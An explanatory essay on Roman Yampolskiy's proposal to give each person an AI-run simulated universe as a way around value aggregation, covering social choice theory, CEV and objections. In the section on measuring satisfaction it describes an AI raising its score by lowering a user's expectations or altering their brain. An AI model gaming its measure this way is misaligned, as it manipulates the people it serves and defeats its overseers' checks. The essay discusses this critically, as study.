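# Roman Yampolskiy's personal universes proposal for the value alignment problem

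## Why it is hard to align one AI with many people

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. In *Personal Universes* (2019), he proposed that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, should give each person a simulated world fitted to their values, so that nobody has to merge the values of all humanity.

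The proposal addresses one part of the value alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to act on the values of the people it serves. Yampolskiy splits the problem into three parts. The first is value extraction, which means learning accurately what a given person values. The second is value aggregation, which means combining many people's values into one set for an AI to act on. The third is building a system that acts on the result.

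Researchers have tried to extract people's values in several ways, including inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a person's goals from behaviour), brain scanning, and learning values from stories. Yampolskiy does not judge between these methods but assumes that one of them, or a later one, will work. He also sets aside the question of how a computer would represent the values. These large assumptions exclude, without solving, some well-known failures, such as an AI that grants a wish literally but in a way nobody wanted. The remaining problem is aggregation, which he calls "the Hard problem of value alignment".

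### Coherent extrapolated volition, for everyone and for one person

Before anyone can combine people's values, they must decide whether to use what people ask for now or what they would ask for if they understood more. Yampolskiy takes as his reference point the answer that AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but not help him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's "volition" is for box B, and "extrapolating" it means working this out from what is known about Fred.

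Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for aligning an AI with all of humanity. That volition is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It is "coherent" because the AI acts only where the extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and settled the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, settled preference in 10% of people might cancel a weak and confused one in 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about. Arbital's later description, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example that nearly everyone, once extrapolated, might want not to be turned into paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI would leave the toppings alone.

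No one knows how much agreement would survive the extrapolation. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler, 2016) raises the same difficulty for a family of moral theories that define moral facts by what idealised advisors would prefer. If the advisors can still disagree after being idealised, someone has to aggregate their preferences too.

Yudkowsky also considered giving every individual their own wish. He thought this could make sense as an end state but not as a starting point, because a collective process could later lead to separate wishes, while a process that began with separate wishes would have no way to change the rules that separated people. The programmers would have to decide permanently, on the first try, who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. His test case is a six-month-old infant, whose mind need not contain a wish to become an adult. An AI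 that served only the infant's own volition might turn it into something else entirely. Yudkowsky wrote this fifteen years before Yampolskiy's paper, but the argument applies to any scheme that starts from individual wishes and cannot be reversed.

Personal CEV is the same idea applied to one person, and it is the target Yampolskiy sets for each personal universe. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) asked whether it escapes the philosopher David Sobel's objections to ideal-advisor theories of a person's good. One objection, "too many voices", is that a person's outlook changes over a lifetime, so there is a series of fully informed versions of that person rather than one, and they may give conflicting advice. Picking one version looks arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to weigh their wishes against each other.

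In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade in a parliament. They offer this as a practical way to find out roughly what someone values, not as a definition of it. One commenter asked why a parliament would settle how to weigh interests within one person if a parliament of humans does not settle how to weigh the interests of different people. Nobody in the comments fully answered, though Yudkowsky called the parliament the best model yet offered. By assuming that extraction will succeed, Yampolskiy therefore also assumes that this smaller aggregation problem can be solved.

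### Majorities that go in circles

Combining preferences is hard even with three people and three options. Suppose an AI has to pick policy X, Y or Z for a town of three people.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Y | Z | X |
| Carla | Z | X | Y |

Ana and Carla prefer X to Y, Ana and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Carla prefer Z to X, so each of these options beats the next by two votes to one. Each person's ranking is sensible, but the majority's preferences run in a circle. Whatever the AI picks, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. If the AI holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order decides the result. Z wins if the first vote is X against Y, X wins if it is Y against Z, and Y wins if it is Z against X.

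This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. If three people rank three options at random, a cycle is fairly rare. Each person can rank the options in six ways, which makes 216 combinations, and 12 of them, or about 6%, give a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that with three or more judges, the chance of a cycle somewhere among the options approaches certainty exponentially fast as options are added. Their proof assumes that each judge draws a ranking at random from the same distribution, which may favour some options over others. Real opinions usually have more structure than that, so the result is better read as a warning about choosing among many options than as an estimate of how often cycles occur in real communities.

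The economist Kenneth Arrow showed around 1950 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. He looked for a method that takes everyone's ranking of three or more options and returns a single ranking for the group, with no circles in it. He added four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* summarises. In plain words:

1. The method has to work for any rankings people might hold.
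2. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
3. There is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.
4. How the group ranks X against Y depends only on how people rank X against Y, and not on where they put Z.

No method meets all of these. Majority voting between pairs satisfies the four conditions but does not always produce a ranking, as with Ana, Ben and Carla.

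If only rankings are available, the usual response is to give up the fourth condition. This allows many voting methods, but they can choose different winners from the same ballots. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and options A, B and C. Under the Borda count, where a first place earns two points and a second place one, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The pairwise majorities form a cycle, so a third method, ranked pairs, discards the narrowest majority and elects B.

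### What Arrow's theorem does not show

Arrow's theorem is about rankings. A ranking records that Ana prefers X to Y but not whether she would give up an arm for X or barely notices the difference. Suppose each person instead scores the policies out of ten:

| Person | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Carla | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 19 | 12 |

The rankings are the same as before, but there is no longer a cycle, and Y wins comfortably because Ana likes her second choice almost as much as her first. The economist Amartya Sen defended using this kind of information when a planner judges people's welfare, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts. But the method requires a point for Ana to be worth the same as a point for Carla. Doubling all of Carla's numbers doesn't change what she prefers or the relative strength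 of her preferences, yet it makes Z win with 22. Arrow held that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning".

Another way out is to restrict which preferences people may have. The economist Duncan Black proved that majority voting between pairs does not cycle if the options lie along a line, say from low taxes to high, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The Condorcet example cannot be arranged in this way, and Morreau (2025) leaves the proof as an exercise in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. With three options on a line, nobody with such preferences ranks the middle one last. But Ana ranks Z last, Ben ranks X last and Carla ranks Y last, so none of the three can go in the middle. Some real disagreements look like positions on a line, but disagreements about how to live often don't, and an AI serving all of humanity could hardly count on people's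 preferences fitting this pattern.

Yampolskiy writes that people's moral preferences are "likely impossible to merge without sacrificing interests of some people", and says that results on voting and optimisation support similar conclusions. On one reading, this is true and hardly needs a theorem, because if two people want incompatible things from the same world, at least one of them will get less than they wanted. The sources he cites do not establish the stronger claim that there is no acceptable way to merge values at all. Arrow's theorem shows that no method using only rankings can meet one particular set of conditions. The work he cites on Condorcet's paradox is about how often cycles occur. Sobel's article, which he cites for the quoted claim, is about the idealised selves of a single person.

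The theorem is also somewhat at odds with the paper's assumption that the AI has accurately learned what each person values. Such an AI would presumably know how strongly people value things, not just how they rank them. It would still lack a common unit, since, as Muehlhauser and Williamson point out, it is unclear how to compare one person's preferences with another's even when both are expressed as numbers. Aggregation therefore stays hard under Yampolskiy's assumptions, but the difficulty lies in choosing between defensible compromises. This weaker claim is probably all his proposal needs, since its main appeal is that nobody has to compromise.

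### How researchers approach aggregation now

AI developers already aggregate values, mostly without meaning to, and much current work starts from this fact. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and the developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores. When raters disagree, the reward model's scores combine their conflicting preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proof that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the usual training method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. That favours answers most people find tolerable over answers that some love and others hate. Real reward models restrict the scores, and the method can then rank one answer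 above another that every rater preferred. Liu and colleagues proved that no single score per answer can represent a group's preferences when they contain a Condorcet cycle. One remedy is to choose at random, with probabilities set so that no rival answer or mixture of answers would win a majority against the choice on average. In the town of three, each policy would get a one-in-three chance. A training method called Nash learning aims at this balance. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) reports that explicit voting rules are still rare in training from human feedback.

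Other researchers prefer to preserve disagreement rather than resolve it, an approach called pluralistic alignment. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) describes three versions: a model can present a range of reasonable answers, reproduce the spread of views in a population, or faithfully adopt a particular perspective when told to. The second is still discussed more than it is practised; *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) found few papers that try to match a model's answers to the measured distribution of human values. Personalisation goes further by treating each user as having their own reward function, estimated from a few choices. Halpern and colleagues note the risk that this exposes people to fewer views and entrenches the ones they already hold. Conitzer and colleagues discuss building separate AIs for different groups, which they compare to diners splitting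 up when they cannot agree on a restaurant. They are wary of this because it may divide people needlessly and because the AIs, unlike the diners, may have to deal with one another and come into conflict. Yampolskiy's proposal takes the division to its limit by giving each person a separate universe.

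## The proposal: a simulated world for each person

The case for personal universes has four steps:

1. People's values conflict because people share one world, and one world cannot be two ways at once.
2. Advanced simulation could give each person a separate world that feels as real as base reality, the physical world where the computers stand.
3. The AI running a personal universe would have to satisfy only the person living in it.
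4. Nobody would then have to merge people's values, so nobody would have to compromise.

Yampolskiy concludes that the approach is "strictly superior for all possible agents" except those who want other agents' values to be less well satisfied.

He put the idea more loosely in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*. He called a personal universe "a glorified video game" and said that "the substrate alignment is the only thing we need to solve". The substrate is the hardware, energy and controlling software that the universes run on. He later added a second requirement, "You still have to align with that individual", but thought this would be much easier than aligning with "8 billion agents plus animals, aliens".

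The proposal would split value alignment into some 8 billion separate problems, one for each person. That is a lot of work, but the same method could handle all of them, and a mistake about one person's values would not make anyone else's world worse. Yampolskiy expects such a system to be less complex overall, and so easier to design and safeguard. This seems right for the part that deals with users' values, though he leaves the security of the underlying machines to future work.

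### Three people and one thermostat

Yampolskiy used room temperature as an example on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Suppose Ana likes a room at 18 degrees, Ben at 21 and Carla at 26. The last three columns show the difference in degrees between the temperature each person wants and the one they get.

| Person | Favourite | Shared room at 21 | Shared room at 22 | Own room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
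| Ben | 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Carla | 26 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 8 | 9 | 0 |

Temperature is an easy case for voting because the options lie along a line, so majorities don't go in circles. 21 degrees beats any other temperature by two votes to one. It also gives the smallest combined miss, since Ana's and Carla's favourites are 8 degrees apart and no shared temperature can bring the total below 8. Someone who cared most about the worst-off person would choose 22 instead, where nobody misses by more than 4. Either way, somebody is uncomfortable. With three rooms, everyone gets exactly the temperature they want, and nobody has to choose between the two rules. Compromise can therefore leave people dissatisfied even where Arrow's theorem causes no trouble, and the proposal promises to remove the need for it.

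The example also suggests that "strictly superior" is slightly too strong. Ben gains nothing, because his own room is at 21 degrees, just as the shared room was. Economists call this kind of change a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps some people and harms nobody. The difference probably matters little in practice, because a whole life includes thousands of such details and almost everyone would gain on at least one of them.

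People can build three rooms without a superintelligence. Simulation would also let them divide things they cannot divide now. Yampolskiy's example is a holy site claimed by two religions, each of which could have the site to itself in a virtual world. This case is harder than temperature because Ana cares only about how warm she feels, while a pilgrim may care about standing on that particular piece of ground.

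### The idea before and after 2019

The idea of private simulated worlds predates Yampolskiy's 2019 paper, which quotes at length from a 2013 essay by the writer Dan Faggella. Faggella argued that complete freedom requires control over one's surroundings, and that people who share a physical world cannot all have it without threatening one another's freedom. Matter and bodies also limit what people can do. In separate virtual worlds, people could visit other times, live without physical danger and do as they liked without affecting anybody else. A "Singleton", a single power ruling the physical world, would protect the computers running these worlds. Faggella's essay contains most of the structure of the 2019 proposal. Yampolskiy's main addition is to offer it as a way around value aggregation, with each person's personal CEV as the target.

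He takes a shorter description from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who imagined countless beings in "simulated paradises of their own choosing". They could have adventure, sex or a proof of P≠NP, a famous unproven conjecture in computer science. (The last of these might be out of reach. A simulation can change the weather but not mathematics, and if the conjecture is false then no universe contains a proof of it.)

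Aaronson's full answer, in Scientific American's *Visions of a Better World* (2018), endorses the idea less strongly than the quotation suggests. He introduced the quoted remark as a reflex from spending so much time with "Singularity people", then described a nearer-term utopia of new knowledge and self-doubting leaders. He had given the same answer in an earlier Scientific American interview, *Scott Aaronson Answers Every Ridiculously Big Question I Throw at Him*, where he also said he knew of nothing in mathematics or physics that ruled out life in a simulated paradise.

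Yampolskiy (2022) republished the proposal as *Metaverse* in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*. The abstract differs from the 2019 version only by one added comma, so the central assumption and the claimed solution had not changed. The new title arguably suits the argument less well than the old one, since "metaverse" usually means a virtual world that people share.

### Life in a personal universe

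A person could enter a personal universe as a perfect software emulation of themselves, or they could keep their living body and experience a fully realistic simulation while robots looked after the body's needs. An emulation is easier to back up, upgrade or return to an earlier state of memory. But Yampolskiy thinks keeping the living body gives a stronger case that the person in the simulation is still the one who entered it.

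Emulation would also allow copies of one person, taken at different ages, to live in separate universes. Yampolskiy mentions this as a way to multiply experiences, but it also partly answers the "too many voices" objection. If a woman's younger and older selves want different lives, each could have one without anyone having to weigh the two against each other. She would still have to decide how to live now, however.

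The AI would fit each world to its user's personal CEV and keep adjusting it as the user's values changed. Yampolskiy allows for universes that are dangerous, competitive or unfair, with challenges that rise to match the user's skill, as in a well-designed video game. A user could be a king, a slave or a villain. He suggests that the other characters could be philosophical zombies, which behave like people but experience nothing, in which case a villain's victims would not suffer.

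Yampolskiy proposes a Universal Turing Test to judge whether a simulation is realistic enough. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. In Yampolskiy's version, a user tries to tell whether a whole environment is synthetic, including any other beings in it. The simulation passes if users consistently can't tell. He thinks simulations might eventually allow finer measurements than base reality does, which would make base reality less believable than the simulations. The test measures only how realistic a world is, not how well it suits its user, so a convincing copy of a prison would pass.

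Users might remember entering even a perfectly realistic simulation. Yampolskiy thinks it "probably desirable" to use technology to make them forget, so that they avoid solipsism syndrome, a feeling that nothing outside one's own mind is real. But someone who doesn't know they are in a simulation can't ask to leave it, undo part of it or visit a friend's, and Yampolskiy doesn't explain how these features would work once users have forgotten. Perhaps the AI could tell when a user would want a reminder, but then the user's ability to leave would depend on the AI understanding them correctly.

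The undo button is for actions and experiences a user regrets. For users who are software, the AI could presumably restore an earlier state of both the world and the user's memory. For a user with a biological brain, it could reset the world, but removing the memory would be harder.

Users could still visit one another, play as other characters and pick up new values. Two or more people could also settle in one universe if they accepted a common set of values. Yampolskiy admits that a shared universe would fit each of them less closely, so he wants them to have a "divorce" option. If Ana and Ben moved in together and set the temperature to 19.5 degrees, each would be 1.5 degrees from their favourite, but they might well think the company was worth it. The proposal therefore still involves some compromise, but only between people who choose it and can return to their own universes.

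### Measuring satisfaction, and wishing carefully

Yampolskiy wants to measure how well each universe serves its user, and suggests several kinds of evidence. Users could rate their lives from inside, or come out and rate a recording of themselves. They could give another rating after trying other universes, potentially all of them, though spending one second in each of 8 billion universes would take about 250 years. Other conscious beings could also review the universe. Yampolskiy also calls users' decisions a "goldmine" of data for improving AI alignment in general.

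He warns that such measures are "notoriously hard to design and easy to abuse". An AI that gets a high score when its user reports being happy can do so by improving the user's life, but also by lowering their expectations or altering their brain so that they report happiness whatever happens. Ratings given after a visit elsewhere help a little, because the user has something to compare with, but they don't help if the AI has changed what the user likes.

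Yampolskiy deals with this by assuming a well-aligned AI that will not hack its user to raise the score. On that assumption, the score mainly helps a well-meaning AI see where it has misread someone, and it can't be relied on to expose an AI willing to cheat. He also advises against evolutionary competition between universes because it could set their superintelligent AIs against one another.

Yampolskiy suggests careful wording as a stopgap for early systems that align poorly with their users. He points to the Open-Source Wish Project, a defunct effort to phrase common wishes, such as happiness, wealth and true love, precisely and safely. Its 2006 wish for immortality is a single sentence of more than 200 words. It specifies how fast the body should heal, limits disabling illness to ten days in a row or fifteen in a year, provides one spoken formula for becoming younger and another for dying,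 and defines "year" and "day". The wish still has loopholes. For example, a gagged prisoner could not use either formula, because each must be spoken five times without interruption. Yampolskiy calls the wish "far from foolproof" and expects a well-aligned system to avoid such problems, which again relies on the proposal's assumption that value extraction will work.

### Computing power and present-day simulations

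Yampolskiy cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom for an estimate that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for "trillions" of simulated universes. But in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted human lives to show how much potential humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He assumed 10¹³ stars, computers that perform 10⁴² operations per second per star, and 10¹⁷ operations per second to simulate a human brain, with not much more for convincing surroundings. Dividing the total computing power by the needs of one brain gives 10³⁸ simulated lives, which he treats as the loss from each century of delay. The article's closest figure to "trillions" is over ten trillion lives lost per second of delay, but that figure is for biological rather than simulated people.

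The slip doesn't weaken the proposal, because Bostrom's assumptions provide far more computing power than it needs. Under them, a single star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds, or about a million billion for every person now alive. If each of 8 billion universes contained 8 billion characters, all simulated in as much detail as a human brain, they would use less than a hundred-thousandth of that capacity. These estimates assume computers the size of planets, and they cover only what the inhabitants would notice, not every atom.

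The simulations available in late 2026 are much more modest. The closest are world models, AI systems that generate a scene as the user moves through it. In November, Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available* that subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use Genie 4, which generates interactive worlds with sound and lets users edit them. A scene stays coherent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in the trial version of Genie 3, according to *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift, according to Popular AI's *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (2026). Other developers put no fixed limit on a session. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes worlds that continue for as long as the user keeps steering them, and World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) describes scenes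 that persist when the user looks away. All of these systems produce pictures and some add sound, but Yampolskiy's proposal calls for every sense and for consistency over a lifetime. World models also build what users ask for, which makes them closer to the Open-Source Wish Project than to a world fitted to someone's personal CEV.

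## Objections: whether private worlds end conflict and are good to live in

Even if the AI learns each person's values correctly and gives everyone a convincing world of their own, people might still have things to fight over, and their lives might lack something that matters.

### Caring how other people live

In the example of the three rooms, Ana likes 18 degrees, Ben 21 and Carla 26. Suppose Ana also thinks it is wrong for anyone to keep a room at a temperature other than 18, and each degree away from 18 in Ben's or Carla's room bothers her as much as a degree in her own. Ana then has an other-regarding preference, meaning a preference about how other people live or what happens to them.

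| Source of Ana's loss | Shared room at 21 | Private rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Her own temperature | 3 | 0 |
| Ben's temperature | 3 | 3 |
| Carla's temperature | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 9 | 11 |

Ana is worse off with private rooms, because Carla can now heat hers to 26. Carla gains 5 degrees of comfort and Ana's loss grows by only 2, so private rooms may well be the better arrangement overall. But judging that requires weighing Carla's gain against Ana's loss, which the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

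The result depends on how much Ana cares about other people's rooms. If she minds a degree in someone else's room *w* times as much as a degree in her own, her total dissatisfaction is 3 + 6*w* with the shared room and 11*w* with private rooms, so she prefers private rooms whenever *w* is below 0.6. Hardly anyone cares more than that about a stranger's thermostat, but plenty of people care more about cruelty, or about children growing up in what they consider the wrong religion, than about their own comfort.

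If several people have strong preferences of this kind, private worlds can be worse for all of them. Suppose Ana and Ben like temperatures 3 degrees apart, and each wants the other to live at the temperature they like themselves. Each loses 1 point for every degree their own room is off and 2 points for every degree the other's is off. In separate rooms, each has the temperature they like but loses 6 points over the other's room. In a shared room at 19.5 degrees, halfway between, each loses 1.5 points for themselves and 3 for the other, a total of 4.5. The economist Amartya Sen proved a general result like this in 1970. If people may have any preferences, no rule can both give at least two people the final say over some private matter and always avoid outcomes that everyone likes less than some alternative.

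Yampolskiy claims that personal universes are better for everyone except agents who value "decreasing quality of value alignment for other agents". Read literally, that exception doesn't cover Ana, who doesn't want Carla to be dissatisfied and would be delighted if Carla came to like 18 degrees. So the claim is false in her case. A broader reading would exclude anyone whose wishes conflict with how other people want to live. The claim would then be true, but it would mean little more than that private worlds suit people who don't mind what happens in other people's.

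The AI could try to satisfy Ana with a universe in which a simulated Ben and Carla keep their rooms at 18 degrees, and let her forget the real people. She would feel fine, but her preference was about the real Carla. Personal CEV is what Ana would want if she knew more, so an AI that contents her by making her know less seems to fail to satisfy it.

A better reply appeals to liberty. A system that counted Ana's opinion of Carla's room would also count a majority's disgust at a minority's religion or sex lives. Many people would probably tolerate things they disapprove of, if these were out of sight, in return for being left alone. Liberty is a good reason to want private worlds, but appealing to it means judging which preferences should count, so the reply answers part of the aggregation problem rather than avoiding it.

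Users could also start from private worlds and trade. If Ben's universe contains something that horrifies Ana but hardly matters to him, and hers contains something that horrifies Ben but hardly matters to her, they could agree to remove both. Yampolskiy's assumption that the AI knows everyone's values would help, since nobody could get a better deal by exaggerating how much they care. The AI would still need rules on how to divide the gains from trade and whether users may keep copies of real people who haven't consented, such as an enemy they would like to punish.

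### The holy site and the uses of conflict

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman suggested that nations are already working out their values together, partly by fighting. Yampolskiy answered with his example of the disputed holy site, saying a virtual one for each religion would solve the problem.

A simulated holy site might satisfy believers who go there for the prayers, the company and the architecture. But another pilgrim may revere the site because of events that took place there and not at the copy. She would presumably still object if the rival religion demolished the original. Yampolskiy asked in an interview, "if you can't tell if it's real or not, what's the difference?" She could answer that she cares about the site's history whether or not she can detect it. He could reply that once everyone lives in simulations, the original can stand empty under the AI's protection. Both sides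 might accept that compromise more readily than they would accept each other's control.

Fridman then asked what happens if people "want to be at tension with each other" and learn about themselves and the world through it. Yampolskiy replied that, if life is a kind of entertainment, the question is how much suffering is reasonable for a video game. He would accept being a little scared but not a game in which children are literally tortured. When Fridman asked whether people need some suffering, Yampolskiy said they do, but he would change the scale so that the worst experiences were close to zero and never negative.

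This reply deals with pain, but Fridman had asked about learning. A personal universe could contain opponents who argue well, but they would be there because they suited the user. A real opponent has their own interests and may be right about something the user would rather not hear. Yudkowsky's original CEV was based on what people would want if they had grown up further together, and personal CEV leaves out the "together". Yampolskiy lets users visit one another and pick up new values, so the loss would mainly affect people who never visit others.

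Strecker-Bischoff, Bekavac and colleagues raise a related worry in *Connecting Personalized Realities* (2026) about a much milder technology, glasses that alter what each wearer sees. If everyone perceives a personalised version of their surroundings, people may find it harder to talk to one another about facts and objects. The researchers suggest letting wearers share parts of their view with people nearby, which resembles the visits between universes in Yampolskiy's proposal. They also suggest building social values into the personalisation, but note that users may find this paternalistic if somebody else imposes it. People in fully separate universes would have less need for common facts, because they would make fewer decisions together. They would still have to make some joint decisions, since all the universes run on the same physical machines.

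### Sharing and owning the machines

Yampolskiy lists how to allocate resources between universes as a concern. The enormous computing power that Bostrom's estimates allow would cover nearly any life that one person could lead. It wouldn't satisfy a user who wants to create as many happy people as possible, because that user could always use another star. Two such users with different ideas of happiness would compete for every star. Equal shares would give people whose wishes need little computing power everything they want but give people with more demanding wishes only a fraction, so they may be less fair than they look. Others might want the AI to leave forests or the Moon as they are instead of turning them into computers.

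Yampolskiy also expects that some users with extreme preferences will try to sabotage other universes or base reality. He thinks the physical world will be simpler to protect once most people, with their complicated wishes, have moved into simulations. That seems plausible for saboteurs, but the move would also leave fewer people able to notice or resist a misuse of power by whoever controls the machines.

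Faggella, whose earlier essay Yampolskiy had quoted, raised this problem in a 2022 essay for the AI research firm Emerj. He uses Yampolskiy's term "personal universes" for a future he expects people to drift into without anyone planning it, because each new private experience is more convenient than what it replaces. He asks how governments could protect people who live almost entirely in virtual worlds from exploitation by the owners of the hardware and software. He also expects data on users' brain activity, heartbeats and facial expressions to become valuable for making content more engaging or addictive. Someone whose home, friends and work are all in one company's simulation has little bargaining power when the price goes up, because leaving is much harder than canceling a streaming service.

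Strecker-Bischoff and colleagues see an early form of this in personalised glasses. Cheaper versions may depend on advertising and the sale of users' data, so that the quality of a person's reality depends on their income, and people who rely on the glasses every day may find ordinary public space lacking without them. One remedy is public provision. In *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, Yampolskiy and Soenke Ziesche, an independent researcher who has written several papers with him, want personalised virtual worlds to be a digital public good, with laws that guarantee everyone access. Public provision would address the price but transfer power over users to governments.

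In the 2019 proposal, a superintelligent AI runs base reality, so no company has to own it. But that AI can't serve just one user, because its decisions about energy, security and admission affect every user. It needs some merged set of values, though a much smaller one than an AI governing a shared world would need. It wouldn't have to settle what people eat, how they worship or how warm they keep their rooms. Shrinking the problem this much would be a real achievement, but people who lost one of the remaining disputes might lose a lot, because their whole world depends on the machines that run it.

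### Simulated inhabitants with values of their own

Yampolskiy had suggested filling personal universes with philosophical zombies, but later in 2019 he co-wrote a direct criticism of this idea. In *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019) argue that nobody knows whether characters designed this way would be conscious, and that designers should allow for the possibility because people have often recognised ethical problems too late. Leaving the characters out would not help much, because few users could be happy for long without company.

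They consider several ways characters might suffer. A user might hurt them deliberately, or unknowingly because their minds are too alien to read. Characters could also harm one another, or suffer from boredom if time passes at a different speed for them. Parts of the software that aren't characters might suffer too, an idea they take from the writer Brian Tomasik. In the worst case, the suffering in a universe would outweigh the bliss of the one person it was built for.

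As a partial remedy, Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose giving every user an extra sense that registers measurements of suffering in the characters they deal with. When the signal passes a threshold, the user has to stop, and if they don't, the system could take control of their actions. This would work best against thoughtless harm. They acknowledge that a sadist could watch characters fight each other, or order one to hurt another, without setting off the sensor. The policy also doesn't cover bored characters or suffering software.

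It also removes some of the freedom that made personal universes attractive. A user who wanted to be a villain could do little harm. Ziesche and Yampolskiy would forbid users to delete conscious characters against their will, except in cases such as self-defence. This rule is hard to reconcile with the undo button, because restoring a universe to an earlier state would erase everything its inhabitants had lived through since.

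If the inhabitants are conscious, they presumably have preferences, and an AI that serves only the user ignores everybody else in that world. A universe with 8 billion conscious inhabitants contains an aggregation problem as large as the one on Earth today. The AI could avoid most of it by designing inhabitants whose values fit the user's, so that all of Carla's neighbours love 26 degrees. Some people would object to making minds to order, and designing compatible inhabitants wouldn't work for a user who wants real enemies. Zombies would be simpler, if they are possible, but designers would need a way to tell a zombie from a conscious being that behaves identically.

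### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would choose the experiences in advance and, once inside, believe everything was really happening. Nozick thought people had good reason to refuse, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, they want contact with a reality that people did not make.

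Faggella takes nearly the opposite view. In his essay for Emerj, he quotes Reddit users who were asked what they really wanted. One wrote, "My dad back. He died 10 days ago." Faggella argues that people want such things only to satisfy the needs behind them, and will adopt whatever satisfies those needs best. If so, a good enough simulation of the father would do. On Nozick's view, the user would only feel that they had their father back, and he would still be dead. Faggella may well be right about what people will adopt, since many now use technologies they once said they would never want. But people can adopt things that are bad for them, so his prediction doesn't show that living in such a simulation would be good for them.

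People might also refuse the machine more because they dislike change than because they value reality. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked university students to imagine learning that their whole life had been a simulation, which they had entered because of a mistake, and that they could now stay or leave. Of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. So did 50% of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and 46% of those given no details of their real life.

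If contact with reality mattered most, most of the students should have left, at least for Monaco. About half preferred the life they knew, so attachment to the familiar probably explains part of the usual reluctance to enter the machine. But about half would also have left for a life they knew nothing about, which is hard to explain if only pleasant experience counts. The students were answering a brief and strange hypothetical, so their answers are a poor guide to what people would do if the choice were real. They do suggest that users of personal universes might stay simply because they were used to them, in which case a low rate of departures would be weak evidence that the universes were good.

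The philosopher David Chalmers disputes the assumption that virtual lives are unreal. Carrigan (2022), in *The ontology of virtual worlds*, summarises his position as "virtual reality is genuine reality". On this view, virtual reality is digital and not physical, but no less real, and people can live fully meaningful lives in it. In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers also points out that Nozick's machine runs a life chosen beforehand, whereas people in ordinary virtual worlds make decisions as they go. Carrigan is sceptical, and asks which conditions make a life meaningful and whether virtual reality can meet them.

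Chalmers's argument helps Yampolskiy. Users of a personal universe would make real choices, and could write real books or prove real theorems. The argument helps less with the holy site, because a virtual shrine can be real and still not be the shrine where the prophet stood. It also helps less if users forget that they are in a simulation. A man who knows he lives in one can value his virtual garden for what it is, but a man who has forgotten may believe that his wife loves him when she is a zombie who feels nothing. His belief would be false even if digital objects are real.

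Yampolskiy wants users to forget that their world is simulated, for the sake of their mental health, and they could agree to this beforehand. Informed consent is better than deception, but it only shows what the person wanted before forgetting. He leaves open how living in a "fake" world would affect people's psychology and well-being, even if they couldn't tell it was fake.

### Meaning supplied by software

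Life may change even for people who don't live in virtual worlds. If AI systems become better than people at all kinds of work, many people could be safe and comfortable but have nothing useful to do. Ziesche and Yampolskiy call this an "i-risk", after the Japanese word *ikigai*, a reason to live. In their paper on the ikigai universe, they propose that AI should create virtual activities to replace the ones it takes away. Doctors might treat simulated patients, scientists might study the physics of invented worlds, and teachers might have simulated pupils. The AI would suggest activities from a survey of the person's interests, somewhat as a dating app suggests partners, and adjust them based on the person's behavior.

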